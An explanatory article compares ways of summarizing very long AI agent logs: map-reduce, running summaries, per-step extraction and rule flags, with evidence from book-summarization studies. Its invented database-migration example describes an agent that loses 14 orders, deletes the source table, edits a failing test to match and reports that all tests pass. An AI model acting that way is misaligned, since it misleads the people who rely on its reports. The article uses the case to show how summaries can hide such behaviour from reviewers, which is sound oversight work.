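# Condensing very long agent trajectories: chunked, hierarchical and extract-then-summarize pipelines

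## Three ways to condense a long agent run, shown on one example

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, querying a database or editing a file. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one, often for hours with nobody watching. The software around the model logs all of this, and anyone who later wants to know what the agent did has to start from the log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as names for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results.

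A trajectory is the whole series of steps in an agent's run, in order. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment (the application or computer on which the agent works) returns an observation. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses o for the observation and divides the action into two parts, reasoning, u, and a tool call, c.

Some of these parts are more reliable than others. The agent may write in its reasoning that it has made progress on a sub-goal when the observation beside it is an error message, so Lyu and colleagues discard the reasoning before they work out what a run achieved. The record also doesn't establish what happened in the world. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with a statement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A summary of a trajectory has these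 weaknesses as well as those introduced by summarizing.

### How long the records are

Length is usually measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. OpenAI estimates that one token is about four characters of English text, or three quarters of a word.

*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) presents a tool for browsing agent logs, with a collection of 3,973 trajectories from coding agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects. The average raw log has 35,664 lines and about 3.05 million characters, or roughly 760,000 tokens. For one pairing of agent and model, the average is over 10 million characters, or more than 2.5 million tokens. These token counts are rough because code and log output split into tokens differently from prose, but the order of magnitude is clear. Each of these runs attempts a single bug fix, and longer assignments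 produce longer records. Most of the transcripts covered in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) were very long, often many millions of tokens.

Token totals for agent runs can count the same text many times, because an agent that rereads its history before each action uses those tokens again. A coding run in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* lasted about 25 hours and used about 13 million tokens, and *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) mentions coding sessions of up to 100 million. If each step of a 100-step run adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long, but an agent that rereads all of it before each step takes in about 10 million. The larger figure matters mainly for the bill, since a reviewer has to handle only the 200,000-token record.

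Even the average log in the *Graphectory Viewer* collection would take a person 40 hours to read, a full working week for one attempted bug fix. This assumes a pace of 238 words a minute, the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), a review of 190 studies. The figure is only a guide to scale, because real reviewers skim and also slow down at code.

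It is often too much for a model as well. A model's context window is the most text, in tokens, that it can take in during one call. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives a range from 32,000 tokens to claimed capacities in the millions, and says that text beyond the limit gets cut off or ignored. *Dynamic System Instructions and Tool Exposure for Efficient Agentic LLMs* (2026) lists windows from 200,000 to 2 million tokens for four commercial models that have all since been superseded. An average log from the bug-fixing collection would fit into some of those windows, but a log of 10 million characters would fit into none. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* also notes that performance can fall as the input grows, even inside the window.

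Reviewers therefore ask for something shorter, but that helps only up to a point. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who delegate work to agents, in runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. Participants typically spent between half an hour and several hours making sense of a run, and all of them had trouble recovering what the agent had decided and why. Suh and colleagues argue that asking the agent for a summary works when researchers know what they want to retrieve. After a long run they often don't, because they still have to find out which decisions mattered and which directions the agent tried and dropped.

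The evidence for any one decision also tends to be spread over messages, tool results and intermediate files, as *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent drops incomplete records from a dataset, which may be reasonable but changes which population the analysis describes. The worked example below is about a few missing records, which are easy to overlook in a million tokens of log.

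### Summarize, extract or flag

The most direct way to shorten a trajectory is to split it into chunks, each a stretch of consecutive steps that goes into one model call, and summarize each chunk. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) points out that cutting at a fixed length can separate an action from its observation, so that a model judges the action without its result. Cutting only between whole steps prevents this, but related steps that are a hundred steps apart can still end up in different chunks.

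In map-reduce summarization, a separate call summarizes each chunk independently (the "map"), and a final call merges the chunk summaries (the "reduce"). The map calls can run at the same time, which makes the method fast. If there are too many chunk summaries for a single merge, hierarchical summarization adds levels, summarizing groups of summaries repeatedly until one text remains.

In a running summary, also known as incremental updating, the model summarizes the first chunk, then revises that summary as it reads each later chunk in order. *ReInAgent* (2025), which describes an agent that operates a phone, includes a prompt of this type. The model receives the existing summary and the newest actions. It must add what is new without repetition and trace causal chains between subtasks, but must not list every specific action. Some designs mix methods, such as the pipeline in *Yet Even Less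 Is Even Better*, a map-reduce that carries some memory forward from one batch of steps to the next.

In per-step extraction, a model or a script fills in a fixed set of fields for every step, such as action, object, result and error, before anyone writes a summary or queries the resulting table. *TraceSIR* (2026) keeps each step in three fields (thought, action, observation) and shortens only the entries that exceed a length threshold. *AMA-Bench* (2026) uses a looser variant, in which the model is prompted to record the key turns in a section of the trajectory and can choose the fields itself, but must copy commands, file names, error messages and numbers, including counts, verbatim.

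The remaining family uses rule-based flags. A rule is a fixed test that a program applies to each step, such as whether the text matches a pattern or a command returned a non-zero exit code. (An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends; by convention, zero means success.) The program marks the steps that meet a rule, and a model is then given those steps and writes the final summary. Rules take almost no compute to run and always flag the same steps in a given run.

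### A database move with 14 missing rows

In this invented example, a company asks a coding agent to move its orders table from an old database to a new one. The agent takes 300 steps of about 4,000 tokens each, so the trajectory is about 1.2 million tokens long. That is not many steps by current standards. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports 3,336 tool calls in a single playthrough of a video game.

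Six of the 300 steps matter here.

- At step 38 the agent counts the rows in the old table and gets 12,480.
- At step 112 it runs its import script. The script skips 14 rows whose dates it cannot parse, prints "12466 rows imported" and ends with exit code 0.
- At step 171 the agent deletes the old table.
- At step 239 a row-count test fails. Its message gives the expected number, 12,480, and the number found, 12,466.
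- At step 240 the agent opens the test file and changes the expected number to 12,466.
- At step 298 it reports that all tests pass.

The company has lost 14 orders, and its test suite now certifies the loss as correct. A map-reduce pipeline cuts the trajectory into six chunks of 50 steps, about 200,000 tokens apiece, and returns these summaries:

| Steps | Chunk summary |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | The agent examined the old database and counted 12,480 rows in the orders table. |
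| 51–100 | It designed the new table and wrote an import script and a test suite, including a row-count test. |
| 101–150 | It imported the orders into the new database. The import ended with exit code 0. |
| 151–200 | It switched the application to the new database and deleted the old orders table. |
| 201–250 | It ran the tests. The expected value in a row-count test did not match the new table, and the agent changed the value to match. |
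| 251–300 | It updated the documentation, ran all tests again and reported that they pass. |

All six summaries are true, and checking the fifth against steps 201 to 250 would reveal no error. The failure message contains both numbers, which might make a reader suspicious, but nothing in those 50 steps shows whether the table is incomplete or the test is out of date. The count that would settle this is at step 38, four chunks earlier.

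The merge call receives the six summaries and an instruction to combine them into one coherent account. It could easily write, "The agent moved the 12,480 orders to the new database, removed the old table, updated an outdated row count in the tests and confirmed that all tests pass." That sentence is false, although every summary behind it is true. It combines the number from the first summary with the import from the third and describes a mismatch as an outdated test. A more cautious merge that left out the number would contain no false statement, but it would still not show that orders are missing.

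If the third summary had included the figure 12,466, the merge call would have received both counts, and the model could have found the loss by comparing them. But a model instructed only to write a coherent account may not make that comparison, and it could easily omit the small discrepancy between numbers in different sentences.

With extra levels, the result depends on how the pipeline groups the chunks. If a hierarchical pipeline first merges chunks 1 to 3 and chunks 4 to 6, the first merge combines the count of the old table with the import. If it merges the chunks in pairs, it combines the two one level higher, after each has been shortened again, which can remove the numbers.

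A running summary is more likely to catch this particular error, because the call that reads steps 101 to 150 also receives a summary of all earlier steps. If that summary still includes "12,480 rows", the model sees both counts when it reads step 112, a point in the run when the old table still exists. But the number must first be kept when the summary is revised after steps 51 to 100, and nothing in the record up to then marks it as important. If that revision drops it, the later calls are no more likely to catch the error than the separate calls of a map-reduce.

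### When the order of steps disappears

Merged summaries often group events by topic instead of listing them in the order they happened, because that is easier to read. A summary of the database move might read, "Migration: orders imported into the new database. Testing: row counts checked, all tests pass. Cleanup: old table deleted."

In the trajectory, the agent deleted the old table 68 steps before the failed test, but most readers would conclude that it checked the row counts first. The order matters because a mismatch found before the deletion can be fixed with one more import. At step 239 the old table was gone, so the agent could neither import from it again nor recount its rows.

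Causal links are lost too. The test failed at step 239 because of the import at step 112, and the tests passed at step 298 because of the edit at step 240. A reader who knows this can see that "all tests pass" is evidence of a cover-up, deliberate or not, but the same statement seems reassuring when it is listed under "Testing". Attaching step numbers to each statement would restore the order with little extra text, and a reader who saw "deleted (171)" next to "row-count test failed (239)" would at least have a reason to ask questions. Someone would still have to work out the causes from the steps themselves.

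### What a table of steps would show

Per-step extraction keeps order by construction, one row to a step. For the six steps the record might look like this:

| Step | Action | Object | Result | Error | Row count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | count | old orders table | success | none | 12,480 |
| 112 | import | new orders table | exit code 0 | none | 12,466 |
| 171 | delete | old orders table | success | none | |
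| 239 | run test | row-count test | failure | count mismatch | 12,466 |
| 240 | edit | row-count test | success | none | |
| 298 | run tests | full test suite | all pass | none | |

Without the last column, the table shows only a successful count, import and deletion, and a failed test that the agent dealt with, so the loss doesn't appear. Whoever chose the fields did so before seeing the run, and that choice determined whether the loss could appear at all. The verbatim rule in *AMA-Bench* offers some protection, because it would copy the full failure message, with both numbers, into the error field at step 239. The reader would still need the count from step 38 to know which number is right.

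The column is also not enough by itself. In the full extracted table, the two counts are 74 rows apart and belong to objects with different names, so somebody has to realize that the new table should hold what the old one held. A person might notice, or a short script could compare the counts for every table the agent copied, if anyone thought to write it. A model that summarizes the extracted table could also catch the difference. Extraction has an advantage over the chunk summaries here because, at some 50 tokens a row, all 300 steps come to about 15,000 tokens, so a single call can cover the whole run.

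### What two rules would flag

A pipeline could reasonably flag every step that returns a non-zero exit code and every step that edits a test file. It would then flag both the failed test at step 239 and the test edit at step 240, so the final summary would probably report that the agent altered a failing test, which is more than the merged chunk summary contained.

The import and the deletion stay unflagged because the import returned exit code 0 and the deletion was a valid command that did what the agent intended. A summary built on the two flags would therefore describe a questionable edit to a test, but omit that orders were lost and that the only other copy of them was gone.

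Recall is the share of the needed steps that a method finds, and precision is the share of the steps it flags that are needed. Suppose a reviewer needs steps 38, 112, 171, 239 and 240 to establish the loss. The rules find two of these five steps, so recall is 40 percent. Both flags are correct, so precision is 100 percent, but it would be lower in a real run of 300 steps, where many harmless commands return a non-zero code. The search tool grep, for example, does so whenever it finds no match. Flagging eight such searches would lower precision to 20 percent.

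The rules also miss the decisive step, the one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Here that is step 112, because a complete import would have made the deletion harmless and the test would have passed as written. Step 171 is also a candidate, because the agent could have repeated the import if it had compared the counts instead of deleting the table. Another rule, a text pattern for commands that delete tables, would catch step 171. Catching step 112 would require a rule that stores the count from step 38 and checks the import against it, and an engineer would probably write such a rule only after an import had lost rows.

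### Three kinds of loss

The example contains three different losses, and they call for different repairs.

A cross-chunk error shows only when someone compares steps from different chunks. The missing orders are an example, because finding them requires both the count in the first chunk and the import in the third. A better summary of either chunk would not reveal them. Larger chunks reduce the number of such errors but don't eliminate them, because related steps can be any distance apart. It helps to add a stage whose task is to compare the relevant facts from the whole run.

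A summary can lose the order and causes of events even when it keeps every fact. The report on the database move that is organized by topic mentions the import, the tests and the deletion, and misleads only because of how it arranges them. Each statement is correct on its own, so a reviewer also has to check the sequence against the trajectory to catch this loss.

Omission is the simplest loss and probably the most common. A 200-word summary of one of these chunks keeps about one word in 750, and the model selects what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. Omission also contributes to the other two losses. Once "12,466" is missing from the third summary, no later stage can compare it with anything. The reader can then recover the number only from the trajectory itself, and needs a way back to it. *Graphectory Viewer* reduces the average log to a graph of about 35 nodes, each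 linked to the full reasoning, actions and observations behind it. The method of Sun and colleagues stores each piece of evidence with its original text and its place in the source. With such a link at "the import ended with exit code 0", a reviewer of the database move could click through to the line "12466 rows imported".

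## Book summaries: merging chunk summaries against updating one running summary

Novels were the first very long texts on which researchers tested these pipelines with language models. Earlier work used shorter documents. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Approach to the Summarization of Long Documents*, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2020) trained models to summarize academic articles one section at a time, and warned that the section summaries might repeat each other because the model wrote each one without seeing the rest. A novel is many times longer, and its plot depends on links between distant chapters, so it resembles an agent's trajectory in at least that respect.

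### OpenAI's recursive summaries (2021)

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-3 with a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Each call in their hierarchical pipeline shortened its text by a factor of five to ten, and each merge typically combined 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries. Books of several hundred thousand words took three rounds of merging. Chunks from late in a book make little sense alone, so each call also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

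The team trained the model on human-written summaries and on people's choices between pairs of model summaries. These people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given to summarize. For a merge, that text consists of other summaries, so a merge could get a perfect rating while repeating a mistake from one of them.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 percent scored 5, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single stage, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

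A side experiment suggests roughly how much information one merge loses. Another model answered questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. Its answers scored 18.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, when it used the final summary, and 21.0 when it used the set of summaries one level below. Some loss was inevitable because the final summary is shorter than that set, but it still affects anyone who reads only the final summary.

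The summaries contained much of the important information, but often read "more as a list of events from the book" than as a coherent account. They lost links between parts of the book in several ways. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Mystery novels pose a different problem, because a detail may turn out to be important only hundreds of pages later. A growing love or resentment can consist of small signs, each too minor for any chapter summary, so the final summary misses a main theme of the book.

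### Merging and updating on 100 new books (2023)

Two years later, GPT-4 could follow the same procedure from written instructions, without special training. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this hierarchical merging with a running summary in *BooookScore*. They bought 100 recently published books because GPT-4 could already recite parts of published summaries of the classics. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, while GPT-4 then had a context window of about 8,000.

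Four annotators read the summaries without the books, marked every passage that confused them and wrote down their question about it. They marked 840 passages in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Chang and colleagues sorted these errors into eight types. The rates below are per 100 sentences.

| Error type | What readers found | Running | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | a person, place or object without needed context | 7.3 | 3.7 |
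| Event omission | an event with key details missing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | a missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | a sudden jump in time or viewpoint | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | the same information twice | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | a detail with no bearing on the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | a contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | faulty or ambiguous wording | 0.8 | 0.7 |

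Merging did better than updating on every type of error except inconsistency, where the two were nearly equal. Annotators agreed with about 80 percent of the marks they checked on summaries they hadn't worked on.

To test more models cheaply, Chang and colleagues replaced the human annotators with GPT-4, whose annotations were judged correct 78 percent of the time, about as often as the humans'. Their metric, BooookScore, is the percentage of a summary's sentences in which GPT-4 finds none of the eight types of error.

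| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Merged | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

The last two rows suggest that repeated revision makes the running summary worse. A book of average length splits into 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens but only three of 88,000, so the larger chunks reduce the number of revisions from 92 to two. With them, the running summary's score rises by 12 points, while merging does not improve.

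Annotators compared the two GPT-4 summaries of each of the 100 books. They found the running summary more detailed for 83 books and the merged summary more detailed for 11. They preferred the merged summary's structure by 59 to 35 and its logic by 53 to 38. Overall, they preferred the merged summary by only 54 to 44, because some would accept confusing passages to get the extra detail.

These scores can miss omissions and factual errors, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to review an agent. The first table counts an "omission" only if the summary itself reveals it, for example by mentioning a mysterious man and never identifying him. If a detail drops out without leaving a loose end, readers aren't confused and the score doesn't fall. The false merged sentence about 12,480 safely moved orders in the database example would probably have been scored as free of errors. Chang and colleagues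 did not measure factual accuracy because the books were so long. When they compared summaries of one novel, they found factual mistakes under every configuration, including a wrong name for a character's mother.

### Why the two methods lose different things

In a merging pipeline, the call that summarizes a chunk has little or no access to the rest of the text. Both teams reduced this problem by passing earlier summaries along, but that helps only when a chunk depends on earlier text. When the model summarizes chapter 2, it still has no information about which details chapter 30 will make important.

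A running summary is also written before the model knows what will matter later. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call this the "write-before-query barrier" in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. A running summary carries earlier context forward, but its space is limited. Chang and colleagues found that models keep adding to it and rarely remove anything, even when the instructions set a length. They needed a separate compression prompt to make the model delete material.

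When a model updates one running summary over 93 chunks, a detail from the first chunk must survive 92 revisions, while a detail from the last chunk faces none. If each of the 93 versions keeps a first-chunk detail with a probability of 99 percent, the detail has only a 39 percent chance of reaching the final summary. If the model instead merges chunk summaries ten at a time, every detail passes through one chunk summary and two merges, wherever it stood in the book. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), which merges passages fetched by a search, uses a tree because the number of successive rewrites then grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages.

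The comparison is slightly unfair to the running summary, because an update can leave most sentences unchanged, while a merge rewrites everything. But three passes that each keep a detail with 90 percent probability preserve it 73 percent of the time. To match that, each of the 93 versions of the running summary would have to keep the detail with a probability of about 99.7 percent.

Several recent papers treat repeated rewriting mathematically. *ConCise* (2026) describes the versions of a running summary as a Markov chain, in which each version depends only on the previous one and the new text, so a lost fact can be recovered only if a later chunk repeats it. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that if each update loses at most a small amount ε of relevant information, the total loss after t updates is at most tε. It also shows that the loss can be zero if the summary has room for everything relevant.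 *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), however, predicts that in practice errors on the final task grow faster than the number of rewrites, because a mistake in one summary also affects what the system looks up for the next.

An append-only record avoids repeatedly rewriting a running summary. In *ConCise*, the model writes a conclusion after each round and never revises it, so early conclusions are preserved. But the record grows with every round, so it will still become too long if the trajectory is long enough.

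Readers can't easily see any of this in the finished text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a text shrank from about 195 words to about 50 as language models passed it along a chain. The models deleted content without replacing it with anything generic, and the remaining text was still coherent. The paper suggests that the shorter length may at least warn readers that something is missing. A pipeline with a fixed target length removes that warning, because its summary is equally long however much it leaves out.

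Zhu and colleagues studied assistants that keep a memory over 50 to 200 sessions and found that, across ten memory systems and six models, accuracy tended to fall as sessions accumulated. Replacing the model that maintained the memory made some systems lose facts they had previously kept, but hardly affected systems that retrieve stored items. A team that keeps a running summary may therefore lose details if it upgrades the summarizing model halfway through a long run.

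### Giving the merge some of the source text

A merge call that sees only summaries cannot check a doubtful statement against the source. Ou and Lapata (2025) argue in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeated merging can amplify false statements, and they tested whether passages from the source would help. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 151 sets of US court documents and 194 recent books, each over 100,000 tokens. They limited chunks and merge inputs to 8,000 tokens.

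The results give only partial support to the idea that merging itself adds errors. One baseline summarized each document in a single call, reading up to the model's limit of 128,000 tokens. On AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the source, the smaller model scored 79.3 with a single call and 72.9 with merging on court documents, and 60.7 and 55.8 on books. For the larger model, the gap shrank to 1.3 points on court documents and 0.1 on books. SummaC, another such measure, showed hardly any difference for either model. Neither measure was used to trace errors from one level to the next, so how fast errors grow with each merge remains unmeasured.

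Ou and Lapata added source text to the merge call in two ways. With "Support", the call receives the summaries plus source passages as evidence, while with "Replace" it receives only the passages. They chose the passages by extracting key sentences, searching the chunk with its summary as the query, or asking the model to cite its sources.

They also used PRISMA, which compares a summary fact by fact with one written by an expert. On books, the larger model scored 42.2 with plain merging, 45.6 with extracted sentences as support, and 23.5 when those sentences replaced the summaries (Replace). On AlignScore, however, Replace beat plain merging, scoring between 59.7 and 78.4 depending on how the passages were chosen, compared with 57.8. Text built from source passages tends to agree with the source whatever it is about, and the Replace summaries often focused on casual dialogue and scenery.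 Checking agent summaries only for accuracy could likewise favor a pipeline that reports true but trivial details.

For one novel, Ou and Lapata also checked individual claims against the text. With extracted sentences as support, 72.7 percent were correct and 18.2 percent wrong. With plain merging, 59.1 percent were correct and 27.3 percent wrong. These percentages match 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, so the improvement may rest on three claims in one book. The gains on PRISMA are small, but they are better evidence that support helps because they appear for both model sizes and both kinds of document.

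Support would help less with omissions. The search uses the chunk summary as its query, and the extraction model learned from summaries which sentences to pick, so both tend to return evidence for what a summary already mentions. In the database example, a search based on "the import ended with exit code 0" might well return the neighbouring line "12466 rows imported". If the summary had left out the import altogether, nothing in the query would have directed the search to that line.

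### Newer tests, and chunks that overlap

*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but measured content instead of coherence. A model had to answer questions about 30 books from summaries of at most 300 tokens, each written around one theme, such as romance or crime. Merging scored slightly higher with both summarizing models. With GPT-4o-mini, answers based on merged summaries scored 22.5 on ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap, against 21.9 for those based on the running summary. The lead was 0.9 points for short books, 0.3 for medium ones and 0.6 for the longest, so it didn't grow with book length.

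This seems to conflict with the annotators' judgment that running summaries are more detailed. The annotators, who hadn't read the books, may have judged how much detail there was, while the questions tested whether it was the right detail. Miyazato and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model is worse at picking out what belongs to the theme when it handles an old summary and a new chunk together. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

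Their books are also in the public domain, and a model may know them from training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 well-known books both from the full text and from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the ones from memory often were. Scores on famous books can therefore overstate how well a pipeline works. A model has no prior knowledge of a new agent run, so it can't restore from memory what the pipeline drops.

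A common fix is to overlap neighbouring chunks, so that related details on either side of a boundary appear together in at least one chunk. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128,000-token tasks. A 1,000-token overlap raised the summarization score from 0.24 to 0.25 with 16,000-token chunks, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.19 with 4,000-token chunks. It also lowered the score on one question-answering task from 0.63 to 0.54. An overlap can only help with details close to a boundary, so it would not help with the two row counts in the database example, which are nearly 300,000 tokens apart.

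Overlap also creates duplicates. The pipeline in *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization* (Sumit, Roy and colleagues, 2026) repeats three sentences between chunks, then removes near-identical sentences from the chunk summaries. It treats two sentences as duplicates if their Jaccard similarity (the number of items they share divided by the number in either) exceeds 0.75. This rule is sensible for news articles, but it can hide discrepancies in an agent trajectory. For example, one summary might say "The agent counted the rows in the orders table and found 12,480" and another might contain the same sentence ending in 12,466. Counted by distinct words, the sentences share 9 of 11, a similarity of 0.82, so the program would delete one of them and the reader would not see that the counts differed.

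### How omissions compound

A cross-chunk error can be detected only if two details survive summarization, so it is more easily lost than any single fact. *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) represents a pipeline as a graph of model calls and bounds the error of each call's output by a function of the errors in its inputs. For omissions, a simple version with probabilities is enough.

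Suppose a pipeline has L levels of summary, counting the chunk summaries as level 1 and the final text as level L. Each detail survives each level with probability r. Two details contradict each other, and the call that writes level m is the first to read both. Before that call, each must survive m − 1 levels, so both arrive with probability r^(2(m−1)). The call notices the conflict and writes it down with probability d. From then on the conflict is a single statement, which has to survive the remaining L − m levels. The probability that it reaches the reader is therefore

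r^(2(m−1)) · d · r^(L−m)

which simplifies to d · r^(L+m−2). Each level by which the meeting is delayed costs another factor of r, because two details are at risk there instead of one.

With the invented values r = 0.9, d = 0.8 and L = 3, a single detail reaches the top with probability 0.9³, or 0.73. A conflict reaches the top with probability 0.65 if both details are in the same chunk (m = 1), 0.58 if they first appear together at level 2, and 0.52 if they first appear together in the final merge. Even a model that never overlooked a conflict (d = 1) would report only 66% of the conflicts in that last group. If d is 0.8 and r is 0.5, which may be more realistic for a number in a log, a single detail reaches the top one time in eight, and a conflict in that group one time in twenty.

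The formula unrealistically assumes that omissions are independent. The same model writes every level with similar instructions, so a detail it treats as minor in a chunk will probably be treated as minor in the merge too. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression first discards specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules.

Suppose half of all details always survive and the other half survive each level with probability 0.8. The average survival rate at the first level is still 0.9, and 76 percent of details reach the top instead of 73. But a conflict between two details from the vulnerable half that meet in the final merge now survives only 33 percent of the time. Running the pipeline again would help much less than independence implies, since the second run would tend to drop the same kinds of detail. Correlation can also help a reviewer, because a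 prompt that makes the model keep one row count will probably make it keep the other.

### Where an agent log differs from a novel

A novel's main characters and conflicts appear in many chapters, so if the summary of one chapter misses them, the summary of another may include them. If one mention reaches the final summary with probability 0.73, the probability that at least one of two independent mentions does is 0.93. Agent logs are repetitive too, but much of the repetition is routine, such as rerunning the same tests or listing the same files. In the database example, the old table's row count appears only once before the agent deletes the table.

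Exact values matter more in an agent's log than in a novel. A novel's summary can say that a character inherited a fortune without giving the sum, but "about 12,500 rows" in a log summary would hide the loss of 14 orders. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) notes that summaries preserve what is salient and makes a coherent story, while later questions often depend on exact values, units, timestamps, negations and rejected options. Larger models may not fix this. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of models that compress text, found that larger ones kept the gist better but were less sensitive to fine relations. In one of its examples, a sentence saying that the dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin, came out with Thorin as the funny one. The same error in a log summary could reverse the meaning of "all tests pass except the row count".

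Novelists usually give important events some space, so a summarizer can use length as a guide to importance. In an agent log, a step's length has no relation to its consequences. A command that deletes a table takes up one line, while a harmless software installation can print thousands.

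## Experiments on when splitting a long input helps

Splitting a text gives each call only a small part of it, but models tend to become less accurate as the input grows. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, which also tested overlapping chunks, Xu, Zhu and colleagues tried to work out when each problem is worse. Their pipeline is a map-reduce, with a "worker" call for each chunk and a "manager" call to merge the results.

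### Where the score goes

Suppose a perfect answer scores S and the pipeline's real answer scores C. Xu and colleagues explain the gap by imagining two better pipelines. In one, every worker returns the best output that the chunk format allows (a summary of at most 100 words, say) and an ideal manager merges these outputs, for a score of A. In the other, the chunk outputs are equally good but the real manager merges them, for a score of B. Then

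C/S = (A/S) · (B/A) · (C/B)

because A and B cancel. A/S is the most that the chunk format can carry. B/A measures how well the manager uses perfect chunk outputs, and C/B measures how much of the score survives the workers' errors.

With invented scores of S = 1, A = 0.90, B = 0.72 and C = 0.54, the three ratios are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, and their product is 0.54. If the loss at each stage is the negative natural logarithm of its ratio, the losses are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.288, which add up to −ln 0.54, or 0.616. Each loss does not depend on the other stages, so the three are comparable. The workers' errors lower the score by 0.18 here and would lower it by 0.25 if nothing else went wrong, but their logarithmic loss is 0.288 in both cases.

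Nobody can measure the three ratios directly, because that would require perfect chunk outputs, so Xu and colleagues vary the chunk size and infer from the scores which loss dominates. Some losses are also hard to classify. In the database example, "12466 rows imported" would have fitted easily into the third chunk summary, so its absence seems to count as a worker's error. But the worker's input gave no reason to keep the number, and a stronger model might drop it too.

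The paper distinguishes three regimes. If all the losses are small, as when the task is to look up a single value, the chunk size hardly matters. If the chunk format causes the largest loss, the answer depends on links between chunks that the outputs don't carry, and better models cannot make up for the missing information. Xu and colleagues call this the "silo effect". If confusion caused by length is the largest loss, which they call "brain fog", splitting helps because each worker reads less text than a single call would.

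### Why splitting should win beyond some length

Xu and colleagues also argue that a split pipeline of weaker models must beat a single call to a stronger model on long enough inputs. They assume that the single call's logarithmic loss, divided by the input length T, rises without limit as T grows. They also assume that the pipeline uses chunks of fixed size and that each chunk adds at most a constant amount of loss, including the loss from merging. The pipeline's total loss is then at most a constant times T, so the single call's loss must exceed it beyond some length.

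The guarantee does not ensure that the split pipeline is accurate. Suppose each chunk holds 10,000 tokens and the score is e^(−loss), where the loss on an input of n chunks is 0.1n for the split pipeline and 0.01n² for the single call. Both score 0.37 at 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, the split pipeline scores 0.14, about seven times the single call's 0.02, but is still wrong most of the time.

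The paper's measurements only partly support the assumption about single calls. On a task of finding, say, the second smallest number in a long list, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.54 at 64,000 tokens to 0.33 at 128,000, so its loss (the negative natural log of accuracy) rose from 0.62 to 1.11. Over that doubling in length, loss grew by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-4o, 2.2 for GPT-4o mini and 2.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, so it grew faster than the length only for the two weaker models. From 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, however, GPT-4o mini's loss grew only about sixfold while the length grew 128-fold. Measurements that stop at 128,000 tokens can't establish how loss grows as the length increases without limit.

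For agent logs, the assumption about the split pipeline is the more doubtful one. It may hold if an agent does a series of separate jobs, because each chunk then depends mainly on its neighbours. But an agent that works on one codebase or database for hours keeps changing something that all its later steps rely on. The number of pairs of chunks grows roughly with the square of the length (6 chunks form 15 pairs, and 60 form 1,770). If a fixed share of those pairs contained a cross-chunk error, the number of errors would grow at the same rate, and the pipeline's loss might too. The proof would then no longer apply, and either method could do better.

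In merging, the manager's input grows with the number of chunks, so length can hurt the manager's performance too. Extra levels of merging keep each input short but let omissions compound. Xu and colleagues assume, without showing it, that the overhead of merging grows no faster than the length.

### What each chunk has to return

The pipeline also has a planner, a call to Qwen2.5 72B that turns the original task into separate instructions for the workers and the manager. Xu and colleagues illustrate the planner with the task of finding the second smallest number in a list.

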